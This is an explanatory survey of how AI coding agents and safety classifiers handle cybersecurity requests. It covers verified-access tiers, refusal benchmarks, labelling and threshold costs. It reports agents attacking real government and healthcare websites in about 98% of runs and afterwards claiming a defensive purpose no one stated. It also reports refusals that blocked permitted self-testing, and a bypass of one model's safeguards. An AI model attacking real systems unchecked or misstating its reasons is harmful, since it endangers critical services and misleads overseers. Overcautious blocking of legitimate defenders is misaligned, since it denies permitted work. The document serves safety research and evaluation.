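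A coding agent can often see more than the request, because it can inspect the system it has been asked to work on. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested whether agents use this evidence when they decide whether to refuse. The researchers, from the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that an agent should identify the target before deciding. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice systems, and decide all other cases by context.

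In the main test, eight models each attempted 20 exercises five times, making 800 runs. The targets were real websites in the four forbidden areas, and the researchers had added their own vulnerable pages to them. The right response was to examine the site, recognise it as real and refuse, which the models did in 18 runs, or about 2%. Six of the eight models refused in at most 5% of their runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 62%, but it had examined the target first in only 13 of those runs.

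The refusals did not match the danger either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of the exercises on the real websites but every exercise in a simpler set that used crude mock-up pages, where an attack could do no harm. Jones and colleagues conclude that the decisions depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than on the system the agent would be attacking.

The agents often had the evidence they needed. Another set of exercises asked them to plan a security test of an unmodified public website without attacking it. The researchers cut off the record after the agent's first look at the site and asked the same model whether the site was real. The models answered correctly in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, yet the agents nearly always went ahead with the task. When asked afterwards why, they cited a defensive purpose in 69% of their explanations, although the request had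 not mentioned one. The low refusal rate in this set is less worrying than in the main test, because planning a security test is a milder request than carrying one out.

The study tested models that developers have since replaced, and it measured the agents' own refusals, which may differ from the decisions of a separate classifier with access to the account's history. An agent that examines the target carefully can discover that a website belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital hired the user to test it. Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably check authorisation and warn that users could easily forge any document an agent asked to see.

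### The verified-access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check some users outside the conversation. Anthropic's scheme is the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started it in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers. By early December 2026, the two companies offered verified access, meaning looser restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, at these levels:

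| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that security flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
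| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and checking reported flaws |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research |

Anthropic requires more of applicants at higher tiers. For Defense Access, it asks for proof of identity, a description of the applicant's security work and basic account protection. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show that the testers are qualified. A specialist testing firm can instead cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Small firms with neither can still apply if they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic and the US government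 jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

OpenAI also considers the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Unlike a password, the key cannot be copied or typed into a fake website.

Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them. Models such as GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer security requests from users with Daybreak Blue. But OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for anyone without Daybreak Red. Red members can also use models specialised for security work, though the most recent, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Daybreak is off by default, even for approved users.

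Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage and the mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious purpose, whoever sends it. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that members own or have explicit permission to test.

Beyond ordinary membership, Anthropic requires security firms to get separate approval for each service they offer clients using Anthropic's models. OpenAI does not allow members to use Daybreak for customers and refers members who want to do so to a partner programme.

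In return, users give up some privacy. Individual applicants to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there when needed, such as for an appeal. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review activity its systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks government IDs. Daybreak membership does not include an exemption from data retention, so organisations have to arrange one separately.

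### Delay, privacy and exclusion

The main argument for verified access is that it lets a developer respond differently to a penetration tester and a criminal who send the same request. The developer can keep strict limits for unverified users and still help many professionals. It also knows whom to contact if there is suspicious activity on an account.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. A company responding to a break-in cannot comfortably wait that long, so it would need to apply before an emergency.

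The privacy risk is unusually high in security work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the stored conversations may describe weaknesses in the user's own product. Records leaked before the user had fixed those weaknesses could help an attacker. Google's CAMP, by contrast, never received the downloaded file, deleted individual requests after two weeks, and kept only summary counts for up to 90 days. An AI developer that wants to find an attack spread over many requests has to keep much more revealing material.

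Some legitimate users can join only at a low tier, or not at all. Independent researchers, however skilled, cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Anthropic said in its October 2026 guidance that it also considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. It has also removed some individuals' access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

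Other people would never think of applying. Cornelißen describes a software developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in their own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix before the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an openly available model. This is one person's experience, and it is unclear which Claude model the developer used. But Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, and as Cornelißen notes, a filter cannot detect who owns a project. Cornelißen also worries that such blocks drive defenders to other providers, while attackers already prefer models without these safeguards.

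### Lessons from stolen certificates

Criminals can also steal or fake a trusted identity, a problem code signing has had for years. The Stuxnet worm, which became famous in 2010, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Kim and colleagues later examined reports on more than a million signed malicious files and found 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen or misused, and 27 that authorities had issued to criminals posing as legitimate companies. Eight of the affected publishers confirmed the misuse, and five of them had not known about it.

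Code signing abuse has continued. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed files that were malicious or unwanted, though many of the signatures were invalid. They could not determine how most of the certificates from recognised authorities came to be abused. Of the 602 cases they could explain, attackers had obtained the publisher's key in 284 and had used a stolen or invented identity to get a certificate in the other 318, which protecting honest publishers' keys would not have prevented.

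Physical security keys and identity checks address different parts of this problem. Physical keys make it harder to take over an approved account, and OpenAI describes them as one of the strongest defences against phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over login details. They do not stop an impostor from getting approved with someone else's documents or through a front company. Anthropic asks for independently checkable evidence, which should make false applications harder, though a well-funded group like GTG-1002 could put considerable effort into a convincing one. Neither measure helps against an approved employee who misuses the access.

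Certificate authorities have also been slow to revoke certificates used to sign malware. Zhao and colleagues found that only 17.56% of these certificates had been revoked. Some malware makers also obtained several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, so they could keep signing malware after losing one. An AI developer faces the same risk if a banned user can return under a new identity.

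Revoking a certificate does not always stop malware signed with it. A signature can carry a trusted timestamp, which keeps it valid after the certificate expires. If an authority revokes the certificate but sets the revocation date too late, malware signed before that date still passes the check. Kim, Kwon and colleagues found cases of this in *The Broken Shield*. They also found failures to pass on news of a revocation, which left computers trusting certificates they should have rejected.

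AI developers have a clear advantage here because every request to a hosted model goes through their own systems. They can close an account without updating millions of computers, and they can keep checking what approved users do, whereas antivirus products have often exempted signed files from scanning. Both depend on noticing the misuse, which is the best argument for keeping members' data despite the loss of privacy. Closing the account stops further help, but the attacker keeps any working exploit the model has already written.

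## Labelling examples and testing the classifier

A classifier's developer needs examples labelled with the correct answers, some to train the classifier and the rest to test it. These labels often come from other detectors. Malware researchers usually take them from antivirus products, and researchers who study refusals increasingly take them from AI models. Wrong labels make a test misleading. Even with correct labels, a test can mislead if its examples are unlike the cases the classifier will handle in use.

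### Votes among antivirus engines

The most reliable label comes from an analyst who takes the file apart, but few files are examined this way. The original version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. Researchers who need hundreds of thousands of labels therefore look up each file on VirusTotal and count how many antivirus engines flag it. *TESSERACT* treats an Android app as clean if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did.

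They left out apps with one, two or three votes, which at the time made up about 13% of AndroZoo, the large public archive of Android apps they used. Leaving these apps out makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier, because the engines agreed least on these apps and a detector in use has to judge them too.

Vote counting works best if the engines' verdicts are independent and don't change over time. Zhu, Shi and colleagues examined both assumptions in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). They surveyed 115 academic papers that had used VirusTotal, then recorded the verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files every day for a year. They had verified the correct labels for some of the files by hand.

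The study supported requiring a minimum number of votes, which made labels more stable when individual engines changed their verdicts. However, a poorly chosen minimum could do harm. Some researchers had relied on a few engines they considered trustworthy, but these did not always perform well. Certain engines also did little analysis of the files and easily raised false alarms.

Some groups of antivirus engines gave strongly correlated verdicts. One vendor may license another's detection technology, or flag a file because its competitors already do. A researcher who requires four votes before labelling a file malicious may therefore be relying on the judgement of a single vendor.

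Verdicts also change as vendors learn about new malware. Pendlebury and colleagues note that engines sometimes pass a file at first and flag it later. They cite evidence that verdicts settle after about a year, which is partly why their dataset contained no apps from after 2016. The 30-day wait behind EMBER2024's clean labels is long enough to catch many early mistakes, but some files labelled clean may still turn out to be malicious.

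A detector trained on these votes learns to reproduce the engines' verdicts, including their errors. If it correctly flags a file that every engine has missed, the test counts a false alarm, as in Google's evaluation of CAMP. A very high score can therefore mean that the detector closely matches existing products, which is less useful than finding the malware they miss.

### Labels for refusals

Research on AI models needs labels for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refused it. Refusal can be hard to label because a model may decline and then supply part of the code anyway, or appear to comply but produce something useless. Someone has to decide which of these answers count as refusals.

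*REFUSAL EVALUATION IN CODING LLMs AND CODE AGENTS* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts each, and the oldest dates from 2023. None has a published figure for how well independent raters agreed on the refusal labels.

The usual figure is Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far a group of raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

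κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the average share of pairs of raters who agree on a case, and C is the share that would agree by chance if the raters assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Suppose P is 90%. If the raters use two labels equally often, C is 50% and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If they give one label to 90% of the cases, C rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Agreement of 90% is less impressive in the second case because raters who nearly always choose the same label will often agree without much thought.

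Without such a figure, a reader cannot tell how much a refusal rate depends on who labelled the examples. In some collections, only the authors assigned labels. In others, labels were based on where the code was found, or came from services that list malicious web addresses, automated scripts or AI judges.

Two collections did include some comparison with human judgements. JailbreakBench supplies 300 examples with human labels for checking its AI judge. MalwareBench had three experts label 300 responses, and found that GPT-4o agreed with them about 80% of the time, compared with about 67% for GPT-4o mini. Two studies using different judges could therefore report different refusal rates for identical answers.

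Waiting helps less with labelling code requests than with labelling malware. An antivirus company may learn more about a suspicious file over the following year and correct its label. With a prompt, the developer may never get better evidence of what the user wanted unless they can see what the user did next.

### Asking for working code or for knowledge

Many of these collections mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. One prompt might ask a model to write a program that records keystrokes, while another asks how such programs work. A working program is ready to use, but a reader still has to put an explanation into practice, and explanations are a normal part of teaching and defending computer systems.

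Models may treat requests for knowledge and requests for code differently. Young and Moody mention an unpublished experiment of their own in which 13 coding models refused nearly all the harmful requests for knowledge but refused matched requests for code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If that is right, a researcher could raise a model's refusal rate just by adding more knowledge requests to the test.

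To separate the two types, Young and Moody (2026), in *A VALIDATED PROMPT BANK FOR MALICIOUS CODE GENERATION*, combined prompts from four existing collections:

1. They started with 17,175 prompts. They removed duplicates, left out the jailbreak versions in MalwareBench, and searched the largest collection for phrases such as "write" or "create a script". This left 3,133 prompts.
2. Five AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, each labelled every prompt as a request for code or for knowledge.
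3. A prompt received whichever label at least three of the five models chose. This produced 1,618 code prompts and 1,515 knowledge prompts.
4. After a final check of length and quality, they kept 1,554 code prompts as the main bank. They also kept 388 knowledge prompts for comparison, all from one of the original collections.

The label depends on the form of the answer. A request to develop a plan for stealing data counts as knowledge because a plan is text, even though "develop" often introduces a request for software. Wording was generally a poor guide to the label. Of the 1,820 prompts that passed the phrase search in CySecBench, the largest collection, the judges classed 1,125 as requests for knowledge.

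The five judges reached a kappa of 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five gave a usable answer, which is "almost perfect" agreement by a common convention. They were unanimous on 2,170 of those prompts. On CySecBench, where the boundary was least clear, kappa was 0.775. On another collection, RMCBench, the majority label was code for every prompt, and kappa was about zero. When nearly all the labels are the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, so kappa can be near zero even if the judges almost always agree.

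A high kappa shows only that the judges agree with one another. Young and Moody did not compare the judges with human raters, and the five models could share a mistake, as related antivirus engines do. Using models from different companies reduces that risk but may not remove it, because the companies train on much of the same public text.

Young and Moody draw two conclusions from an earlier finding that GPT-4's safety ratings had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. In their review, they warn that AI judges therefore need a human check. In their paper on the prompt bank, they cite the finding in support of using AI judges, because the median human annotator in that study managed only 0.51. Both readings are reasonable, since an AI judge may do as well as a typical person on a task where typical people are not very consistent.

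The bank's judges decided only whether each prompt asked for code. They relied on the original collections for whether it was harmful, which is the harder question for a safety classifier. The kappa of 0.876 therefore doesn't measure whether experts would agree on which code requests to block. It also doesn't cover refusals, for which the review found agreement figures missing.

### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

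Even with perfect labels, the 13 collections would give different results because they test different things. The review reports the following examples:

| Collection | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 requests for malicious code, some in words and some with existing code to work on | 28.71% refused overall: 40.36% of those in words, 11.52% of those with code |
| MalwareBench | 320 requests for malicious code, first plainly and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak | 60.93% refused when plain, 39.92% with jailbreaks |
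| CIRCLE | 1,260 requests to run code that would use up a computer's processor, memory or disk space | 7.1% refused by o4-mini, 0.5% by GPT-4.1 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 ordinary-looking requests from developers | 12.7% to 43.8% of answers contained malicious code, depending on the model |

The RMCBench average depends heavily on how many prompts of each type the benchmark includes. With a different mix, the same models could have averaged anywhere from about 12% to 40%.

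Scam2Prompt tests whether a model puts scam web addresses in its code when the prompt states no malicious purpose. It is not really a test of refusals, because a model that refused these requests would be turning away developers with apparently ordinary work. The better response is to write the code without the scam address, so a classifier would have to examine the output to catch a failure. Scam2Prompt also includes only prompts that had already produced malicious code from all four models used to build the collection, so its results do not show how often ordinary requests lead to malicious code.

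Young and Moody conclude that a general claim such as "this model refuses 80% of malicious-code requests" has no clear meaning. They recommend that researchers state how they chose the prompts, use a shared set of malware categories and report how well the raters agreed. They disclose that they offer their own prompt bank as an example of how to follow some of these recommendations.

A classifier also needs to be tested on harmless requests, because harmful ones alone cannot reveal false alarms. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of only harmful requests. JailbreakBench therefore pairs its 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones, and the second version of Meta's CyberSecEval measures how often models refuse harmless security requests that look suspicious.

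### Training on the future

Malware researchers ran into similar problems with test data earlier and have measured the effect. A standard way to test a detector is cross-validation, in which the researcher splits a collection at random into, say, ten parts, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. This works well if future samples resemble past ones.

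Splitting malware files randomly into training and test sets gives the detector information it could not have in use. Suppose a new malware family appears in 2016. The split will put some of its members in the training data and others in the test, so the detector can recognise the test files by their resemblance to files it has already seen. A detector installed in 2015 would have had no examples of the family to learn from. Random splits can also train a detector on files from 2018 and then test it on files from 2015.

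Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test, and Kan and colleagues kept them when they extended the study:

1. Every file in the training data must be older than every file in the test data.
2. Within each test period, the clean and malicious files must come from the same span of time.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share that the detector would meet in use.

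The second condition addresses the less obvious mistake of collecting malware from one year and clean apps from a later one. The detector may then learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of harmful apps from clean ones. For example, it may pick out the newer apps because they use Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

The same thing could happen to an AI safety classifier. If a developer generated the harmful examples with a language model and took the harmless ones from real users, the classifier might learn to recognise the language model's style. It would score very well on a test built the same way but could miss harmful requests from an attacker who writes like an ordinary user.

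The third condition matters because precision depends on the base rate. When Kan and colleagues removed clean apps from a test and kept the malware the same, recall barely changed but precision rose, so the detector looked better although it had not improved.

This condition applies only to the test, so a developer may change the mix in the training data to get a different balance of errors. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in a detector's training data from about 10% to 95%. Over four years of test data, the detector's misses fell from 13,251 to 5,878, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

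### Measuring performance over time

To compare detectors, Kan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is low if either of them is low. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5, but an F1 score of only 0.18. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a developer who considers misses much worse than false alarms. F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases, because precision does.

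A single F1 score for several years would hide any decline, so Kan and colleagues calculate one for each month and combine them into a measure they call Area Under Time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in period k, such as the F1 score for that month, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. A detector with perfect scores in every period would have an AUT of 1.

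Suppose that a detector's F1 scores in four successive periods are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5:

1. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55.
2. They add up to 2.10.
3. Dividing by N − 1, which is 3, gives an AUT of 0.70.

A detector that started at 0.5 and rose to 0.9 through the same scores would also have an AUT of 0.70. AUT therefore shows how well a detector did over a whole period, but not whether it was getting better or worse at the end. A reader needs the monthly scores or separate AUTs for shorter periods to see that.

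### How far the scores fell

Kan and colleagues applied the three conditions to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They tested two well-known detectors: Drebin, a fairly simple statistical model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network. Both use the same information about each app, such as the permissions it requests.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware (F1) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
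| Random split, 10% malware (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014 and tested on the next 48 months, about 10% malware (AUT of F1) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The first score overstated how close the problem was to being solved. Correcting the share of malware lowered the score, and putting the apps in time order lowered it much more. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. An antivirus company would retrain its detectors, but Kan and colleagues did not do so during this test, so the later figures show how detectors perform without retraining. They also found that performance declined less for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

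Unrealistic tests can also rank detectors in the wrong order. The original study by Pendlebury and colleagues, which covered 2014 to 2016, included a third detector, MaMaDroid. Its creators had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, the highest of the three, using data in which 86% of the apps were malware. Under realistic conditions it performed worst, with an AUT of 0.32 over 24 months, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for the neural network.

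The neural network's lead did not last either. In the larger study, DeepDrebin still scored slightly higher than Drebin over the first 24 months (0.64 to 0.61), but the two were about equal over the full 48 months. A researcher who had stopped after 24 months could reasonably have concluded that neural networks hold up better over time.

### Two accepted datasets, two answers

Later work by several of the same researchers showed that these conditions were not enough. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that other researchers had used in studies at leading security conferences. Both datasets met the three conditions, and the comparison covered the same years, 2014 to 2018. Yet all five detectors in the study scored consistently higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent.

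The datasets differed in several ways:

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
| Source of malware | VirusShare, a malware archive | Mostly Google Play, with some from two Chinese app stores |
| Date used for each app | First upload to VirusTotal | Date recorded in the app's own files |
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |

The number of votes may account for some of the gap. Malware that 15 engines recognise is likely to be better known and easier to detect than malware that only four recognise. New families also steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, while APIGraph showed no clear trend, so less of what a detector learned from APIGraph's 2014 malware may have become outdated.

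A test can follow the rule about time order and still train a detector on apps from the future if the dates are unreliable. The build date in an app's files can be wrong, and may be long before the app reached users. Chow and colleagues trained the five detectors on 2016 apps from Transcendent and tested them on apps from the next two years. When they sorted the apps by the date in the files, performance looked stable. When they used the date on which AndroZoo collected each app, which is usually within days of its release on Google Play, the performance of all five declined through 2017 and the first half of 2018.

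The year chosen for training also mattered, especially in Transcendent. A detector could look good because its training year was typical of what followed, or because little changed in the years after it. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". It could make one detector look better than another when a different starting year would reverse the result.

Transcendent covers the same period as the dataset Kan and colleagues used, and has the same number of apps and of malicious apps. The fall they measured would therefore probably have been smaller on APIGraph. Their main point still holds, since time order and the share of malware clearly affect the scores, but 0.50 is Drebin's result on one collection and not a general measure of how well it works. A successor paper, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026), reports that such discrepancies persist even when researchers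 use a realistic time order and share of malware.

### One system, two test sets

Microsoft's Project Ire shows how much the choice of cases can matter for a single system. It is an AI agent that takes software apart with analysis tools and decides whether it is malicious. In *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), Microsoft reported two tests:

| | Public collection of Windows drivers | Nearly 4,000 "hard-target" files |
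|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows work with hardware. The second test used files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify and that were waiting for a human expert. The files were also newer than the training data of the system's language models, so that data could not have included information about them.

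These figures give an F1 score of about 0.90 on the drivers and 0.40 on the harder files. When the system flagged one of the harder files, it was usually right, but it missed about three quarters of the malware among them. The published rates imply that roughly half the files in each set were malicious, so the share of malware does not explain the difference in F1.

Both results are accurate, and the second is not necessarily disappointing, because each file that Project Ire correctly flagged was one the other tools had left for a person to examine. But a reader who saw only the first result would expect it to catch most malware, and one who saw only the second might think it nearly useless on ordinary files.

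### How to read a published score

These questions apply equally to a malware detector and to a classifier that judges code requests:

- Where did the cases come from? Researchers may have picked prompts because earlier models failed on them, or files because other tools could not classify them. Scores on such cases will usually be lower than scores on everyday ones.
- What are their dates? The test cases should be newer than the training data, including the training data of any language model inside the classifier. It also matters whether a date shows when someone created a case or when it first reached users.
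- Who labelled them? A good report explains how often the raters agreed, whether anyone compared AI judges with people, and what happened to the doubtful cases. If the researchers dropped those cases, the classifier will probably do worse in use.
- What share of the cases was harmful? Precision and F1 apply only to a similar mix. If every case was harmful, the result gives no information about false alarms.
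- Are the cases real or synthetic? OpenAI tested the first Codex model's refusals on synthetic requests and on ones that its policy experts wrote. None of the methods that Young and Moody list for building the 13 public collections uses records of what people actually asked a model to do. A high score on invented requests is evidence that a model or classifier recognises what its testers thought of, and real attackers may ask for something else.

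## Setting the threshold when harmful requests are rare

A classifier that has done well in testing still needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a request. A sensible threshold depends on how rare harmful requests are. If nearly every request is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Three quantities determine a classifier's precision: the base rate p, the recall R and the false-alarm rate F.

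1. A share p of all cases is harmful. The classifier flags a share R of those, so correct flags make up pR of all cases.
2. The remaining share, 1 − p, is harmless. The classifier flags a share F of those, so false alarms make up (1 − p)F of all cases.
3. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

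Suppose that a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier has a recall of 95%:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only about 1%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time.

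The base rate in this example is an assumption. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many code requests are harmful. Companies sometimes publish the share of traffic their classifiers block, but that figure includes false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson brought this lesson to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Intrusion detection searches records of computer activity for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack.

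Even a detector that caught all of these would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, while raising its false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do, and doubted that detectors could reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that these figures also rest on assumed base rates. A journal version, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, followed in 2000.

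Axelsson worried mainly that security officers would learn to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. When a safety classifier blocks requests automatically, no officer reviews the alarms, so the false ones block users' harmless requests. Axelsson's point applies directly where staff review flagged accounts before closing them.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. A ROC curve plots one against the other, from a detector that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A researcher who reports only that a detector caught 99% of malware may simply have chosen a low threshold.

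Malware researchers often fix the false-alarm rate at a low level and report recall at that rate. The rate has to be low because a scanner checks so many clean files. On a computer with 200,000 of them, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 2,000 false alarms. A detector's performance at a 20% false-alarm rate matters little, because nobody would run it at that setting.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports comparable figures for AI classifiers. It compares five products built to screen prompts with general-purpose models simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of the benign ones. NeMo, the best of the five products, flagged 18.9% of the benign prompts, though with a wide margin of error. On directly worded requests about malware and hacking, GPT-4 caught 96.7% and a product called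 LLM Guard caught none. Developers have since replaced the models in this test, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The table compares these results with those of the malware detectors from earlier sections. The last column shows the precision each would have if one case in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example above.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
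|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues, high-security setting (2001) | 8.87% | 98.79% | 0.11% |
| Schultz and colleagues, mail-server setting (2001) | 0.39% | 65.62% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 as a judge of prompts, Mariaccia and colleagues (2025) | 1.5% | about 87% | 0.58% |
| Standard model on EMBER2024 (2025) | 1% | 94.48% | 0.94% |
| Microsoft's Project Ire on "hard-target" files (2025) | 4% | 26% | 0.06% |

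The mail-server setting misses a third of new malware but has the highest precision in the table. Malware detectors usually have much higher precision than the last column shows, because malware is more common than one file in 10,000. At the 10% base rate that Kan and colleagues use for Android apps, a detector with the EMBER2024 model's error rates would have a precision of 91%.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a classifier flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Mariaccia and colleagues had 990 prompts before they added jailbreak versions, and only some of those were harmless.

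### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The choice of threshold is a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that, given its score, a request has a probability q of being harmful. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, allowing the request has an expected cost of qM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

q / (1 − q) > A / M

If allowing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Blocking requests just above that threshold can be the right decision even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

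For the classifier as a whole, the average cost per request is:

p(1 − R)M + (1 − p)FA

A developer can use this to compare two thresholds. Suppose that, in the same million requests, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones at the higher threshold, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and 95 at the lower threshold, with a 1% rate. The lower threshold catches five more harmful requests but adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 1,800 for each extra catch. At $5 of lost user time per false alarm, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the average miss costs more than $9,000.

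That average has to include the many misses that lead to no damage. If only one missed request in 100 led to a successful attack, the attack would have to cost more than $900,000 to justify the lower threshold. Some intrusions cost that much, but a developer would need to estimate how often a missed request leads to one.

When the possible harm is severe enough, the rule can justify a very large number of false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reasoning for blocking almost all biology queries at the model's launch. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic enough to outweigh the frustration of legitimate users. It also compared the broad block with holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have made people with no interest in biology wait as well.

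Anthropic did not quantify these downsides. Without numbers, a large enough harm can seem to justify blocking almost anything. But the rule counts only the harm that the extra blocks prevent. If a wider block catches no additional harmful requests, it only adds false alarms, however severe the harm might be.

### When another model would give the same help

A block prevents less harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If nine out of ten blocked attackers would switch to another model and succeed anyway, blocking would prevent only a tenth of the damage. The average miss in the example above would then have to cause $90,000 of damage, instead of $9,000, for the lower threshold to be worthwhile.

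In June 2026, Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, spotted the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Blocking this behaviour on Fable 5 therefore probably prevented little harm, but it did add false alarms.

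Anthropic's later policy is closer to what the cost rule suggests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did.

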